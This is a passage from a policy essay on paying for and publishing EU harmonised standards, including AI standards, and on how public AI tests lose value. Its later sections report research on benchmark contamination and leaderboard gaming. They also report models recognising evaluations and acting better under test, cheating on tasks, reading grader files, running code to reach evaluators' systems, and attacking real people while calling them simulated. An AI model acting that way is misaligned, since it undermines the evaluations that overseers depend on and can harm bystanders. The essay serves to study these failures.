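Cheaper participation would not fix this either. According to its 2025 fee table, DIN charges a company with two to ten employees €400 a year for membership and gives it a discount equal to the €1,320 basic fee for committee work. A company with 20,000 employees pays about €20,000 and gets no such discount. These terms are generous to small firms, but a founder who spent 20 days a year on a committee would give up nearly a tenth of their working time, while losing one employee for 20 days would make little difference to the larger company.

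Governments pay for some of the people whom industry doesn't send to standards bodies. DIN's entry in the German parliament's lobby register (Deutscher Bundestag, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags*, 2026) lists 22 public grants for 2025. The justice ministry gave just under €1 million for the office of DIN's consumer council. The environment ministry gave about €1.35 million, part of which goes to a unit that coordinates environmental interests. The British government pays the travel and related costs of consumer representatives on BSI's committees. This funding probably makes standards more independent of industry, although a government could withdraw it.

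A standards body that relies on sales also has a financial interest in laws that refer to its standards, because it gains customers when a law makes a standard hard to avoid. DIN spent about €1.13 million on lobbying in 2025, and it states in its register entry that it encourages lawmakers to refer to standards in laws and regulations. It says such references keep the law lean and flexible, which is a respectable reason.

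The independence argument is therefore a better reason to have many sources of income than to charge for every document. If DIN lost its sales of harmonised standards, it would still have income from other standards, members, companies and several ministries. Whether that income would be enough depends on the size of the loss.

### What free harmonised standards would cost DIN

DIN doesn't publish its income from harmonised standards, but we can make a high estimate. Suppose all €56.2 million of DIN's own income in 2023 came from selling documents, which certainly overstates its sales. Harmonised standards make up about 14.5% of CEN and CENELEC's catalogue. If they account for the same share of DIN's sales, they would bring in about €8.1 million a year.

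Harmonised standards may well sell better than the rest, because companies need them to comply with EU law. If each sold three times as well as an ordinary standard, the 14.5 harmonised standards in every 100 would sell as much as 43.4 ordinary ones. Adding the other 85.5 gives a total of 128.9, so harmonised standards would make up about 34% of sales, or €18.9 million.

DIN would lose all of this only if every buyer switched to the free version. Some would still pay for a copy they could download, search and share with colleagues, so the table also shows the effect of losing a third of sales.

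| How well harmonised standards sell | All sales lost | A third of sales lost |
|---|---|---|
| As well as other standards | €8.1 million | €2.7 million |
| Three times as well | €18.9 million | €6.3 million |

The 22 public grants in the lobby register total between €11.5 million and €11.7 million. Replacing all the lost sales revenue with public money would mean increasing them by about 70% in the first case and 160% in the second. That is a large increase for DIN's funders, but it would cost only roughly 10 to 23 cents per resident of Germany a year. If members paid instead, their fees, now €9.8 million in total, would have to rise by more than 80% in the first case and almost triple in the second.

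DIN could absorb the smaller losses for a while. Its 2025 surplus of €4.2 million would cover the €2.7 million but only about half of the €8.1 million.

The estimate is probably too high. DIN's own income includes rent, interest and services, and many of the roughly 35,000 standards in its catalogue aren't European, so harmonised standards are closer to a tenth of what it sells. But nobody outside DIN knows whether "three times as well" is right. If the true figure were five times, the upper estimate would be nearly €26 million.

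The effect on a small national body could be greater. By the same method, a hypothetical body with an income of €3 million, 80% of it from selling standards, would lose about €350,000 or €810,000, and the higher figure is more than a quarter of its income. A ministry could easily replace that money, as Slovenia's has done, but if the government refused, the body would have to cut staff or translations.

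The Court's April 2026 ruling on cigarette tests might suggest that the EU would have to pay this bill. In 2025 the EU and its EFTA partners committed about €8.3 million in grants to CEN and CENELEC's work, with €2.4 million for their central office and €5.8 million for particular projects. The lower estimate for DIN alone is almost as large, and CEN has 33 other members. Current EU funding would therefore cover little of the compensation unless most buyers kept paying.

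### What has happened since 2024

Just after the 2024 judgment, Fortuna reported in *Court ruling casts doubt on bloc’s standards bodies' funding* that the decision could slow a lucrative business. The accounts published since show no such effect. DIN's turnover rose from €57.3 million in 2023 to €64.7 million in 2024, according to its 2024 accounts. It rose again to €74.7 million in 2025. IEC reported record income for 2025. ISO's net result rose from 1.4 million Swiss francs in 2024 to 3.6 million in 2025, according to minutes from the Japanese Standards Association (JSA).

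DIN's turnover grew by 30% in 2025, but its other operating income fell by €8 million, so the two together grew by only 2%. DIN introduced its new participation fees that year, and it may have started to count money from companies as turnover that it had previously recorded elsewhere. Sales of standards could have risen, stayed flat or fallen slightly, and these accounts don't show which.

So far, DIN lets people read only a selection of harmonised standards for free, and only on screen. Two years of healthy accounts are therefore decent evidence that limited read-only access is affordable, but weak evidence about free download or reuse.

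### Who pays for AI standards and tests

No published budget covers the AI committee, JTC 21, because its costs are spread over many organisations. Danish Standards runs the secretariat. The experts' employers pay for most of the drafting time, and public money covers some of the rest. North Rhine-Westphalia, a German state, gave DIN between €220,000 and €230,000 for AI standardisation in 2025. DIN's information technology committee also credits the federal economy ministry with helping it develop new topics that year. Two European research projects, NoLeFa and AIRISE, began formally cooperating with JTC 21 in 2025, but CEN's report doesn't give the amount of EU project money that went to AI.

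Employers' contributions are probably much larger than these grants. If an expert costs an employer €100,000 a year and spends a quarter of their time on AI standards, the whole North Rhine-Westphalia grant would cover that time for about nine experts, which a large AI company could fund itself.

Michael Veale, a professor at University College London, told Fortuna in 2024 that free access would not solve this problem. He said that standards on fundamental rights, such as those for the AI Act, would still be developed in private from "a very limited set of expertise". Charging for standards doesn't solve it either. Governments with limited money for AI standards would do more for the committee's independence by paying for experts from trade unions, consumer groups and small firms than by protecting document sales.

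Free AI tests have different sponsors. The UK government pays for Inspect, its AI Security Institute's free software toolkit for running AI evaluations. MLCommons, which runs the AILuminate benchmark, relies on support from its members, including Google and Meta. MLCommons has used AILuminate to grade models from both companies, so they help support an organisation that judges their products.

This is a conflict of interest even if nobody acts on it. A member could improve its model's grade indirectly by arguing in a working group for leaving out a type of harm that the model handles badly, or for a more lenient threshold, and it might well believe its own arguments. How much pressure it could apply depends partly on its share of the organisation's income. If 100 members funded the budget equally, losing one would cost 1% of it. If five AI developers paid half of the budget in equal shares,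 each could take away 10% by leaving.

Selling the benchmark's documentation would be a poor remedy, because the main buyers would probably be the same developers, and outside researchers would find it harder to check the method for favouritism. Better remedies would be to limit how much any one developer can contribute, give people from outside the industry a say over thresholds, and keep the test prompts secret from members as well as the public. Secret prompts have a continuing cost that a published standard doesn't, because someone has to pay to replace them when they leak.

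## What surveys and natural experiments show about who a price keeps out

Standards bodies' financial accounts give some idea of what free access would cost them. It is harder to find out how prices affect readers, because nobody records who decided not to buy. The available evidence consists of list prices, interested groups' responses to consultations, and studies of what happened when other technical texts became cheaper or easier to get.

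### What the founders would pay

EN 18286 is only one of the documents the two founders would want for their hiring software. At least seven of the standards drafted for the AI Act are relevant to the software.

| Document | Subject |
|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness |
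| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity |
| prEN 18283 | Bias |
| prEN 18284 | Datasets |

Several of these standards are still drafts, so not all of them have list prices. European standards typically cost €50 to €200 each, so all seven would cost €350 to €1,400. If the founders also need three of the documents that these standards refer to, the total would be €500 to €2,000, or twice that if each founder needs a single-user copy.

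Buying the standards is a small part of what compliance costs. In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission estimated that an average high-risk system would cost €6,000 to €7,000 to bring into compliance, plus €3,000 to €7,500 to verify. A supporting study put the cost of setting up a quality management system from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, which can't be realistic for a two-person company but gives an idea of the scale. Reading the standards costs money too. If a founder spends ten days on them and her time is worth €500 a day, that costs €5,000, two and a half times the highest price for one set.

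The founders would probably pay, reluctantly. The journalist, though, doesn't have to comply with anything and may not know which document she needs. Suppose she wants to find out whether the standards require companies to test how hiring software treats disabled applicants. If one of the ten documents contains such a rule and she buys them one at a time in random order, she will have to buy five or six on average to find it. If none does, she has to buy all ten to be sure. Free catalogue descriptions would narrow the search, but an editor who might approve €1,000 for a major investigation won't approve it for one paragraph.

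So a price of this size probably deters mostly people who want to check a single point or who don't know whether a document will be useful to them. It probably deters few companies that have to comply.

### What the consultations asked, and whom

The European Commission's consultations are a poor test of this prediction. Its evaluation of Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's law on standardisation, drew on a study by three consultancies and research bodies, and on public consultations, targeted surveys and interviews. The *Executive Summary of the Evaluation of Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012* (2025) concludes that harmonised standards need to be more accessible, but attributes this need to the court rulings and does not estimate how many people go without a standard because of its price. It also reports "a lack of solid data" on what complying with the system costs businesses and civil society groups.

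A public consultation followed in late 2025, open to citizens, companies, trade unions and public authorities. ECOS, an environmental group that works on standards, reproduces the questions in its response, *Public Consultation on the proposal for a revision of Regulation (EU) No*. The Commission introduced the questions on access by saying that existing efforts to provide it "have proven insufficient" and that access was "a matter of legal compliance and fair competition". It then asked respondents how far they agreed that the legally relevant content of standards "should be published and freely accessible by default".

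After that introduction, high agreement wouldn't mean much. BusinessEurope (2024) had already complained of "leading questions" in the survey for the earlier evaluation. It wants to safeguard copyright, so it had a motive to discredit that survey, but the same complaint would have been fair about these access questions.

A bigger problem is that the Commission asked people for their opinions about access rather than their experiences. Respondents could say whether standards were too long, whether the right one was easy to find, and whether they needed it in their own language. In its questions on access, the Commission did not ask whether they had ever needed a standard and failed to get it, or why. A survey with those questions, and with price, language and difficulty as possible reasons, would be much more useful even with a few hundred respondents.

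The Commission consulted again in spring 2026 through a targeted survey. EPF's *Review of the EU Standardisation Regulation* (2026), a copy of the survey from the federation of wood-panel makers, shows that it was meant for companies and industry organisations. According to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, shortly before the Commission finished its impact assessment in May, it had again consulted businesses, industry associations and standards organisations, which are the groups that a price is least likely to keep out.

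In the United States, the Office of the Federal Register invited comments on the 2012 petition for free online access to standards, and again in 2013 on its own proposed rule. Because anyone could write in, the comments are a good record of the arguments but don't show how many people had been unable to read a standard.

### What the interested groups complained about

The groups that represent small firms and other users of standards put surprisingly little emphasis on price. SBS (2024), the position paper in which Small Business Standards responded to the evaluation, did list small firms' access to standards among the principles that needed fuller implementation, alongside participation and timely delivery. But it thought the regulation did not need amending. DIGITAL SME's *A European standardisation system suited for new technology trends and SME needs*, which the association of small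 digital firms wrote in consultation with its members, concentrates on four issues:

- inclusiveness;
- technical specifications for computing and their use in public procurement;
- the deployment of standards;
- the link between standards and public policy.

The price of documents could come under deployment, but it isn't a headline concern.

These organisations work to get small firms onto committees, so they presumably care more about participation than about the price of a €100 PDF. The two-person companies that might disagree probably didn't answer the consultation.

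EuroCommerce (2025) is better evidence because it speaks for retailers and wholesalers, who mostly use harmonised standards rather than write them. Its many complaints, some about the work on AI Act standards, include that outsiders can't see working drafts or learn who argued for what, that companies have to pay to join national committees, and that working groups sometimes meet on the same day. It doesn't complain about the price of finished standards. That fits the founders' figures, since a business that sells products under these rules can usually afford the text.

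Larger manufacturers worry more about who will pay if the texts become free. Orgalim's *From delay to delivery* (2025) calls for a sustainable way to finance free access to the legally relevant content, and warns that failing to compensate copyright owners could separate European standards from international ones. Orgalim's members trade worldwide and want European and international standards to match. They also already contribute a lot of work to standards. Orgalim cites a Commission estimate that industry experts' work on voluntary standards was worth around €1 billion a year between 2013 and 2015.

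Consumer groups made the strongest complaint about access. ANEC and BEUC's *For a 'Standardisation Governance Act'* (2024) argues that a consumer organisation with the text of a standard could notice when a product presumed to be legal doesn't meet it. Free texts could also help researchers and the authorities that check products on the market. The two groups add that copyright prevents committee experts from circulating drafts to outside organisations for comment. They find this particularly striking for AI standards, which deal with discrimination and transparency.

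Both groups receive EU funding, and they ask for more public money for consumer participation. But free access to finished standards would not obviously bring them income, so their argument is less self-interested than most of the others. Its weakness is that they describe what people could do with the texts but cite no case in which someone had to give up because of the price.

### How many people have used free access

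People's behaviour is often better evidence than their answers to a consultation. According to figures circulated by the Council of the European Union, by March 2025, a year after the 2024 judgment, the Commission had received around 350 requests for documents, covering around 500 eligible standards.

That is about one request a day from the whole EU. The low number could mean that few people want to read harmonised standards and that the price kept out hardly anyone, but it could also reflect the rather awkward request procedure. Companies that had already bought a standard had no reason to request it, and other readers may have used the national portals. The figures also don't measure demand for AI standards, because the first AI Act standard had not yet been cited.

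Standards bodies probably have better data. ISO let people read some standards free during the Covid-19 pandemic, and IEEE gives away selected AI ethics standards through its sponsored GET Program. Neither appears to have published a comparison of readership before and after free access, although web page visits are easy to count. Without the earlier figure, even a large number of downloads would not show how many readers the price had kept out.

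Slovenia made all harmonised standards free to access in January 2025, while Germany's standards body opened only a selection, so the difference between the two countries could show who a price keeps out. A researcher could compare how often people opened the same standards in each country before and after Slovenia's change, and ask new readers who they were and what they wanted. If most were engineers at firms that used to buy copies, free access would mainly save existing customers money. If many were lawyers, students or people from very small firms, the price had been keeping readers out.

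### German science books and American patent libraries

Researchers have studied this question more carefully for other technical texts. The best evidence comes from natural experiments, in which outside events change access for some people or documents but not others, and researchers compare the two groups.

During the Second World War, the US government let American publishers reprint German-owned science books without the copyright owners' permission. Barbara Biasi and Petra Moser (2021), in *Effects of Copyrights on Science*, compared later citations to these books with citations to Swiss books in the same fields, which kept their copyright. Prices of the reprinted books fell by about 25% on average, and citations to them rose by about 67%. In an earlier version of the paper, each 10% price cut was associated with a 43% increase in citations.

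Cheaper books reached more libraries, including those of less affluent institutions, and citations grew most in places that had gained copies. Biasi and Moser also found an effect when they counted new PhDs and US patents that drew on the books, so the result doesn't depend on citations alone.

Applying those percentages to ISO/IEC 42001 would be a mistake. The war had disrupted trade with Germany, so the reprints may have made some books obtainable as well as cheaper. The readers were also trained scientists with research to publish. The finding that carries over best is that the people who benefited had the skills to use a text but worked at places that couldn't easily afford it. A computer science lecturer at a poorly funded university, or a programmer who works on open-source testing tools in her spare time, may be in that position today.

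*Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, by Jeffrey Furman, Markus Nagler and Martin Watzinger (2021), studied distance rather than price as a barrier. Before the internet, Americans who wanted to read patents often had to travel to a library that held them. From 1975 the US patent office greatly expanded its network of these libraries. After a library opened, local patenting rose by 8% to 20% compared with similar areas. Inventors also began to use more ideas from outside their region, and the effect disappeared in fields where patents contain less useful information. Both findings suggest that people were learning from the documents.

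Local patenting might have risen anyway in places where a library chose to join, although comparing similar areas reduces this worry. Patent libraries also had staff trained to help people search, and some of the benefit may have come from them. Either way, inconvenience can keep people from reading a standard even when it is free. A right to request a document from Brussels is worth having, but using it is more like travelling to a distant library than visiting a local one.

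*Open access, readership, citations* (Philip Davis, 2011) reported a randomised experiment in 36 journals, in which 712 articles chosen at random were free to read from the start and 2,533 others stayed behind a paywall. The free articles had significantly more downloads and a broader audience in their first year, but over three years other researchers cited them no more often than the rest. The likely reason is that researchers who write papers in a field mostly have access to its journals already, and the additional readers were people who don't write such papers.

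The results for books and articles are compatible. Lower prices increased follow-on work when they gave access to people who could build on the text but had lacked it, as with the German books. When those people already had the text, making it free mainly brought in other kinds of readers.

AI standards have both kinds of audience. Free access would change little for professional auditors, who resemble researchers with a good library because their firms buy the standards they work with, or for judges, who can usually get the text from the parties. Academics' access depends on the wealth of their university. Journalists, trade unions and rejected job applicants are more like Davis's additional readers. They would use a standard in a newspaper story, a complaint or a lawsuit, and none of these studies counted such uses. The research therefore suggests that free AI standards would find new readers,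 but it gives no direct evidence on whether those readers would make AI systems safer or fairer.

### Would outsiders be able to use the text?

Many people who work on AI testing would say that price is a side issue, because outsiders mainly lack expertise and computing power. ECOS's budget supports them on expertise. For an organisation that wants to influence standards, salaries matter far more than the price of the documents. ECOS put about €2.1 million into standardisation in 2024, including some €1.5 million from an EU grant, and has the equivalent of 16 full-time staff working on it. At €200 each, all the harmonised standards from CEN and CENELEC would cost a little over a third of that €2.1 million.

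The same is true of running a test. The imagined chatbot test has 300 prompts and two people who grade every reply. If each grader spends two minutes on a reply, grading takes 20 hours in total, which costs €1,250 at €500 for an eight-hour day. Sending 300 prompts to a chatbot needs very little computing power, though tests of AI systems on long tasks can need a great deal. A €200 document adds 16% to the cost of grading, which is annoying but unlikely to stop anyone who has found the graders.

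The main obstacle for outsiders evaluating hiring software is access, rather than expertise or computing power. They would need the software and preferably data on real applicants, and the founders have no obvious reason to hand over either, even if the standards are free.

Expert readers find things that others miss. The Commission pays consultants to check draft harmonised standards, and ANEC and BEUC quote Commission figures showing that fewer than 28% of the consultants' assessments between 2016 and 2020 were positive, mainly because the drafts didn't fit EU law. Free access would not have given ordinary readers the consultants' expertise, but the result also shows that a committee's text benefits from readers who had no part in writing it. ANEC and BEUC want such assessments published with the reasons, which would let people without the expertise use the consultants' analysis.

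The argument about expertise is strongest as a reason to doubt that free standards would lead many outsiders to run their own tests. It is weaker for checking whether a company followed the rules, which can take little more than careful reading. For example, the draft standard on bias has providers set their error tolerances before they test. A lawyer for a rejected applicant could therefore ask the company when it set the tolerance and when it ran the test. If the test came first, the company may have chosen a tolerance that its software had already met. The lawyer needs no computing power and not much statistics to ask this, but she has to know that the rule exists.

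## What experiments show about AI tests whose contents become public

A lawyer can question a company about its test without seeing any of the test items. That matters because publication can spoil an AI test in three ways:

- Contamination lets a model recall the answers to items in its training data instead of working them out.
- Developers tune a model to the kind of question on the test, without training it on the questions themselves.
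- A model learns to recognise tests, and behaves better in them than elsewhere.

Contamination requires access to the test items, but tuning and recognition may require only a description of how the test works, so they are possible objections to publishing a test method, and perhaps even the text of a standard.

### What a leak adds to a score

Suppose a chatbot must respond safely to at least 85% of a set of dangerous prompts to pass a test, and its true rate is 80%, so it should fail. But suppose 30% of the prompts have leaked into its training data, and it responds safely to all of those. If it also responds safely to 80% of the other prompts, which is 56% of the whole test, its total score is 86% and it passes.

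In general, if a share c of the items has leaked and the true pass rate is p, then:

observed pass rate = (1 − c)p + c

A leak adds c(1 − p) to a system's pass rate, where c is the share of items leaked and p is the true pass rate, so it raises the scores of bad systems more than good ones. With 30% of the items leaked, a chatbot with a true pass rate of 50% gains 15 points, while one with a true pass rate of 95% gains 1.5. The chatbot in the example needs a leak of 25% to reach the bar.

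Leaks also weaken tests that allow no failures. If 270 of a test's 300 prompts had leaked, only 30 would still be useful. A chatbot that gives a harmful reply to one prompt in a hundred would then pass about 74% of the time instead of 5%.

The formula assumes that the model passes every leaked item and the leaked items are as hard as the rest. It still gives sensible answers for real tests. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy (2026) checked 513 questions from MMLU, a public multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, found 13.8% contaminated, and estimated that this raised scores by 3.0 to 5.4 points, depending on the category. With c = 0.138, the formula gives the same range for models with true pass rates of roughly 60% to 80%.

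### Public questions against fresh ones

Researchers can measure inflation more directly by writing new questions that match the public ones and testing models on both sets. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, did this for GSM8k, a set of school maths problems public since 2021. Human writers produced 1,205 new problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI.

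The comparison is valid only if the new problems are as hard as the old ones, so the team checked this. People shown four old problems and one new one picked out the new one 22% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. People solved an average of 4.07 old problems and 4.36 new ones in 15 minutes, so the new set was, if anything, slightly easier. Two models whose training data predated GSM8k did about equally well on both sets.

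The worst models scored 8% lower on the new problems. Several model families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse on them at almost every size, but the best models of the time showed little or no drop. The largest Mistral model was the only one in its family without a drop. Zhang and colleagues doubted that Mistral had taken special care with that model's data. They thought it more likely that strong models had learned enough arithmetic to solve the problems without having seen the answers. This fits the formula, since a leak adds little when p is close to 1.

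Leaks may still matter for strong models. Primary school arithmetic was becoming too easy for them by 2024, so a leak could add few points to their scores. It could add more on a test hard enough to separate the best models.

*CoEval* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a small model to memorise 200 public science questions, then tested it on those and on 100 fresh ones. It answered every public question correctly but only 74% of the fresh ones. Before this training, the model had also scored about 10 points higher on the public questions, so they were probably easier. Memorisation would then explain about 16 points of the 26-point gap, although this figure is rather uncertain because there were only 100 fresh questions.

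Developers rarely leak a test on purpose, and outsiders usually can't inspect their training data. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaked tests without access to that data. It gave four base models, which have had only their initial training, questions from 20 public benchmarks and let them keep writing after they had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base often wrote out other questions from the same test with their official answers, none of which were in its input. In one case it reproduced a typo. It wrote out 96% of the programming problems in the HumanEval benchmark and 80% of GSM8k. The figures for DeepSeek's base model were 9% and under 1%.

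When the researchers marked every leaked item wrong, ERNIE's average score fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. This adjustment is deliberately harsh, because the model might have solved many of the leaked items anyway. The published figures imply that it answered about 92% of the leaked GSM8k questions correctly, and about 86% of the others. If the others were not in its training data, the leak added only about 5 points to its GSM8k score. But since ERNIE could reproduce four-fifths of the test, it was quite possibly trained on the rest too, in which case the 86% is also inflated.

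The same paper repeats a test called MaxxBench, by Lo and Lo, which makes small changes to 89 familiar programming tasks. Scores fell by 13 to 16 points. Unlike GSM1k, this comparison includes no evidence that people find the original and changed tasks equally hard, so some of the drop may be because the changed tasks are harder.

*AusClinBench* (2026), a test of how well models know Australian clinical policy, is a useful contrast because it is new. It has 30 public items and 112 hidden ones, and only 7 of 28 models scored higher on the public items. The paper notes that this comparison is not a test of contamination, but it provides a baseline. If later models score higher on the public items than on the hidden ones, a leak will be a likely explanation.

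| Comparison | Public items | Fresh, changed or hidden items |
|---|---|---|
| *CoEval*: small model that memorised the public items | 100% | 74% |
| *CoEval*: clean base model | 62.5% | 53% |
| MaxxBench: Kimi K3.1 Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% |
| MaxxBench: DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% |
| *AusClinBench*: 28 models together | 68.3% | 72.0% |

In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, because of contamination, and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that all the models it probed, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce the original solution or exact wording from some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of these, the tests required a parameter that the task description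 didn't explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes.

Secrecy would have done little to protect this benchmark, because its tasks came from public open-source repositories, where the bugs and their fixes were available before the test existed. A held-out test set is safe only if its creators write the items themselves or take them from somewhere that model developers don't collect data.

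### Tuning to a test without its items

Developers can raise a score without training on any test items. The best-documented case is Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few companies could privately test many versions of a model there and publish only the best score. They identified 27 private versions from Meta in the period leading up to its Llama 4 release.

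This kind of selection raises scores even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose a developer has 27 versions of a chatbot, each with a true pass rate of 80%, and tests each one on 300 new prompts. A single version has less than a 2% chance of scoring 85% or more by luck, but the chance that at least one version does is about 35%. Keeping the prompts secret would not prevent this, as long as the developer chooses which result to report.

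Singh and colleagues also measured what a developer could gain by training on data from the site. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of that improvement may be real, because the data consists of questions that people actually ask. But access to the data was very unequal. The team estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than a third.

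Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. Their main proposals would make the site more open by publishing every score permanently and setting a public limit on private versions. Hiding the Arena's rules more carefully would not have solved either problem, because the companies that benefited already had privileged access.

### Models that suspect a test

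A safety test with secret items and honest reporting can still mislead if the model behaves well because it thinks it is being tested. The UK's AI Security Institute examined several obstacles to monitoring AI systems in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026). According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, in 96% of runs of one pre-release test Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

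The 96% figure alone does not show that the model can recognise tests, because a model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100%. Researchers also need to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. In a July 2026 cybersecurity evaluation at AISI, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the test, while wrongly stating that they were simulated. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, add that some models state that they are in a simulation even in deployment. They advise evaluators to take bad behaviour seriously even if the model claims to think that nothing is real.

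Other tests measure more directly whether models recognize evaluations. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor. Opus 4.6 mentioned this awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, so counting such remarks can badly understate how often models recognize tests.

Newer AI models usually, but not always, show more awareness that they are being tested. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. But *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that a preview version of Opus 4.5 showed less unprompted awareness than the older Sonnet 4.5.

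It is less clear how much models change their behaviour when they are aware of being tested. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains, with some justification, that Anthropic gives little idea of whether these choices became better or worse, or by how much.

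Two experiments on telling models about a test had apparently conflicting results. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, took a task that tempts models to cheat and added one line saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely moved, from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and came from a couple of days' work. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found no significant difference when they told a model only that it was in an evaluation. When they also told it what the evaluation measured, scores moved substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct or incorrect.

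These results may be compatible, because peralice's line also hinted at what the benchmark measured. If so, the sensitive information is what the grader is looking for, and a published test method would explain that.

However, Hsu and Arnesen also found that all six models they studied did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real use, and that the gap was largest for models that most often stated the wrong objective. Some models may therefore fail tests because they misunderstand them. For those models, a clear public method could make scores more accurate, but it could also inflate them.

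Training can evidently make a model more alert to tests even if it hasn't read about them. 钟 (2026) reports in *你的AI在干活还是在刷分？* that during a single training run of OpenAI's o3, the share of alignment tests in which the model wrote that it seemed to be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. None of these studies compares how often models recognise published and unpublished tests, so they can't show how much publication increases recognition.

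### Training on a description of a test

Publishing a standard would put a description of a test into future training data, but not the test items themselves. Descriptions alone can change how a model behaves. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an early example from 2023, in which Berglund and colleagues trained a model on text describing Pangolin, a fictional chatbot that speaks German. When they later prompted the model as Pangolin, it answered in German.

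The experiment closest to publishing a test method comes from OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) made two copies each of versions of o3 from different points in its training. They trained one copy on invented memos, articles and papers in which the automatic grader rewarded finishing a task, while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. The other copy's documents swapped what the grader rewarded and what the leaders preferred. Neither set of documents contained test items or showed an AI model acting on this information.

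The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents it had read described a grader that rewarded finishing, and 9% of the time if they described one that rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Later training had made the model much more sensitive to what it read about the grader.

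The late version broke its promise about as often with the first set of documents as it had with none. Most of the change therefore came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty, and those made the model behave better. A safety standard would presumably resemble them, since it rewards safe behaviour. But the model might be honest only where it expects a grader to reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues argue that such a model could do well on safety evaluations and still behave badly where oversight is weak or absent.

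There are good reasons not to apply these numbers directly to a standard. The versions of o3 had received no safety training. The researchers also wanted the documents to have a strong effect, and in their usual set-up each copy of the model was trained on about 20 million tokens (words or parts of words). A standard of 30,000 words would be perhaps 40,000 tokens, a five-hundredth of that, mixed with trillions of others in a model's training data. Guides and articles about the standard would add to the total, but probably not enough to match the experiment.

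As a control, the team also tested beliefs about fictional EU laws on coding style. As training went on, the model increasingly favored the grader over other authorities, but its preferences among those authorities changed little. A description of how a grader awards points may therefore affect a model more than a description of what the law requires. If so, publishing a detailed scoring rule would be riskier than publishing a clause such as "the provider shall test for bias", but the evidence is thin.

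A model may find the scoring rule even if it is unpublished. Versions of o3 looked for or read the grader's files in up to a third of runs on some tests. Testers have to secure those files whether or not they publish the scoring rule.

### Errors that secrecy can hide

A faulty test can mislead people as badly as a leaked one. If a tenth of the items reject correct answers, a system with a true pass rate of 90% will score 81% and miss an 85% threshold it should have met. Faults can also raise scores by giving full marks to a wrong answer or a shortcut.

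SWE-bench Verified had many such faults even though OpenAI had tried hard to prevent them. The original SWE-bench, which another group made in 2023, was public, so OpenAI could examine it and see that some tasks were unclear and some checks rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had three experts review each of 1,699 tasks and kept 500. In the later audit, engineers examined 138 of those 500 tasks, ones that o3 often failed, and found serious problems in 59.4% of the 138. One task's checks required a function name that the task description never mentioned, so a programmer who fixed the bug but chose another name would fail.

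Those faulty tasks make up at least 16% of the benchmark. If no correct solution could pass any of them, a perfect programmer would score 84% at most. The faults and the contamination also made each other worse, because a model that had seen the original solution could guess the unstated requirements and pass tasks that an equally good model would fail without having seen it.

This example only partly supports openness. SWE-bench Verified was public for 18 months before OpenAI reported the full extent of the problem, so publishing a test doesn't mean anyone will check it thoroughly. But many people can check a public test, including competitors with a reason to look for mistakes. Singh and colleagues could expose the selective reporting on Chatbot Arena only because they assembled records of two million comparisons, most of them public. Outside researchers have also found flaws in Terminal-Bench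 4.0, a set of tasks for AI agents. One task let a model score well by taking shortcuts, and peralice found that Fable 5.2 cheated on it.

Faults in secret tests are harder to count because outsiders usually learn of them only if the owner admits them. AISI disclosed that it had accidentally made one of its cybersecurity tests impossible to solve. The model being tested kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's systems, which set off a security alert. If the model had given up instead, there would have been no alert, and its failure could have looked like a lack of skill.

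The GSM1k team wrote 2,108 new problems, and about 35% failed its checks, which included having other people solve each problem without seeing the answer. These were school arithmetic problems with a single whole-number answer. Deciding whether a chatbot's reply about a toxic gas is dangerous is much harder, so a secret safety test without similar checks could contain many mistakes.

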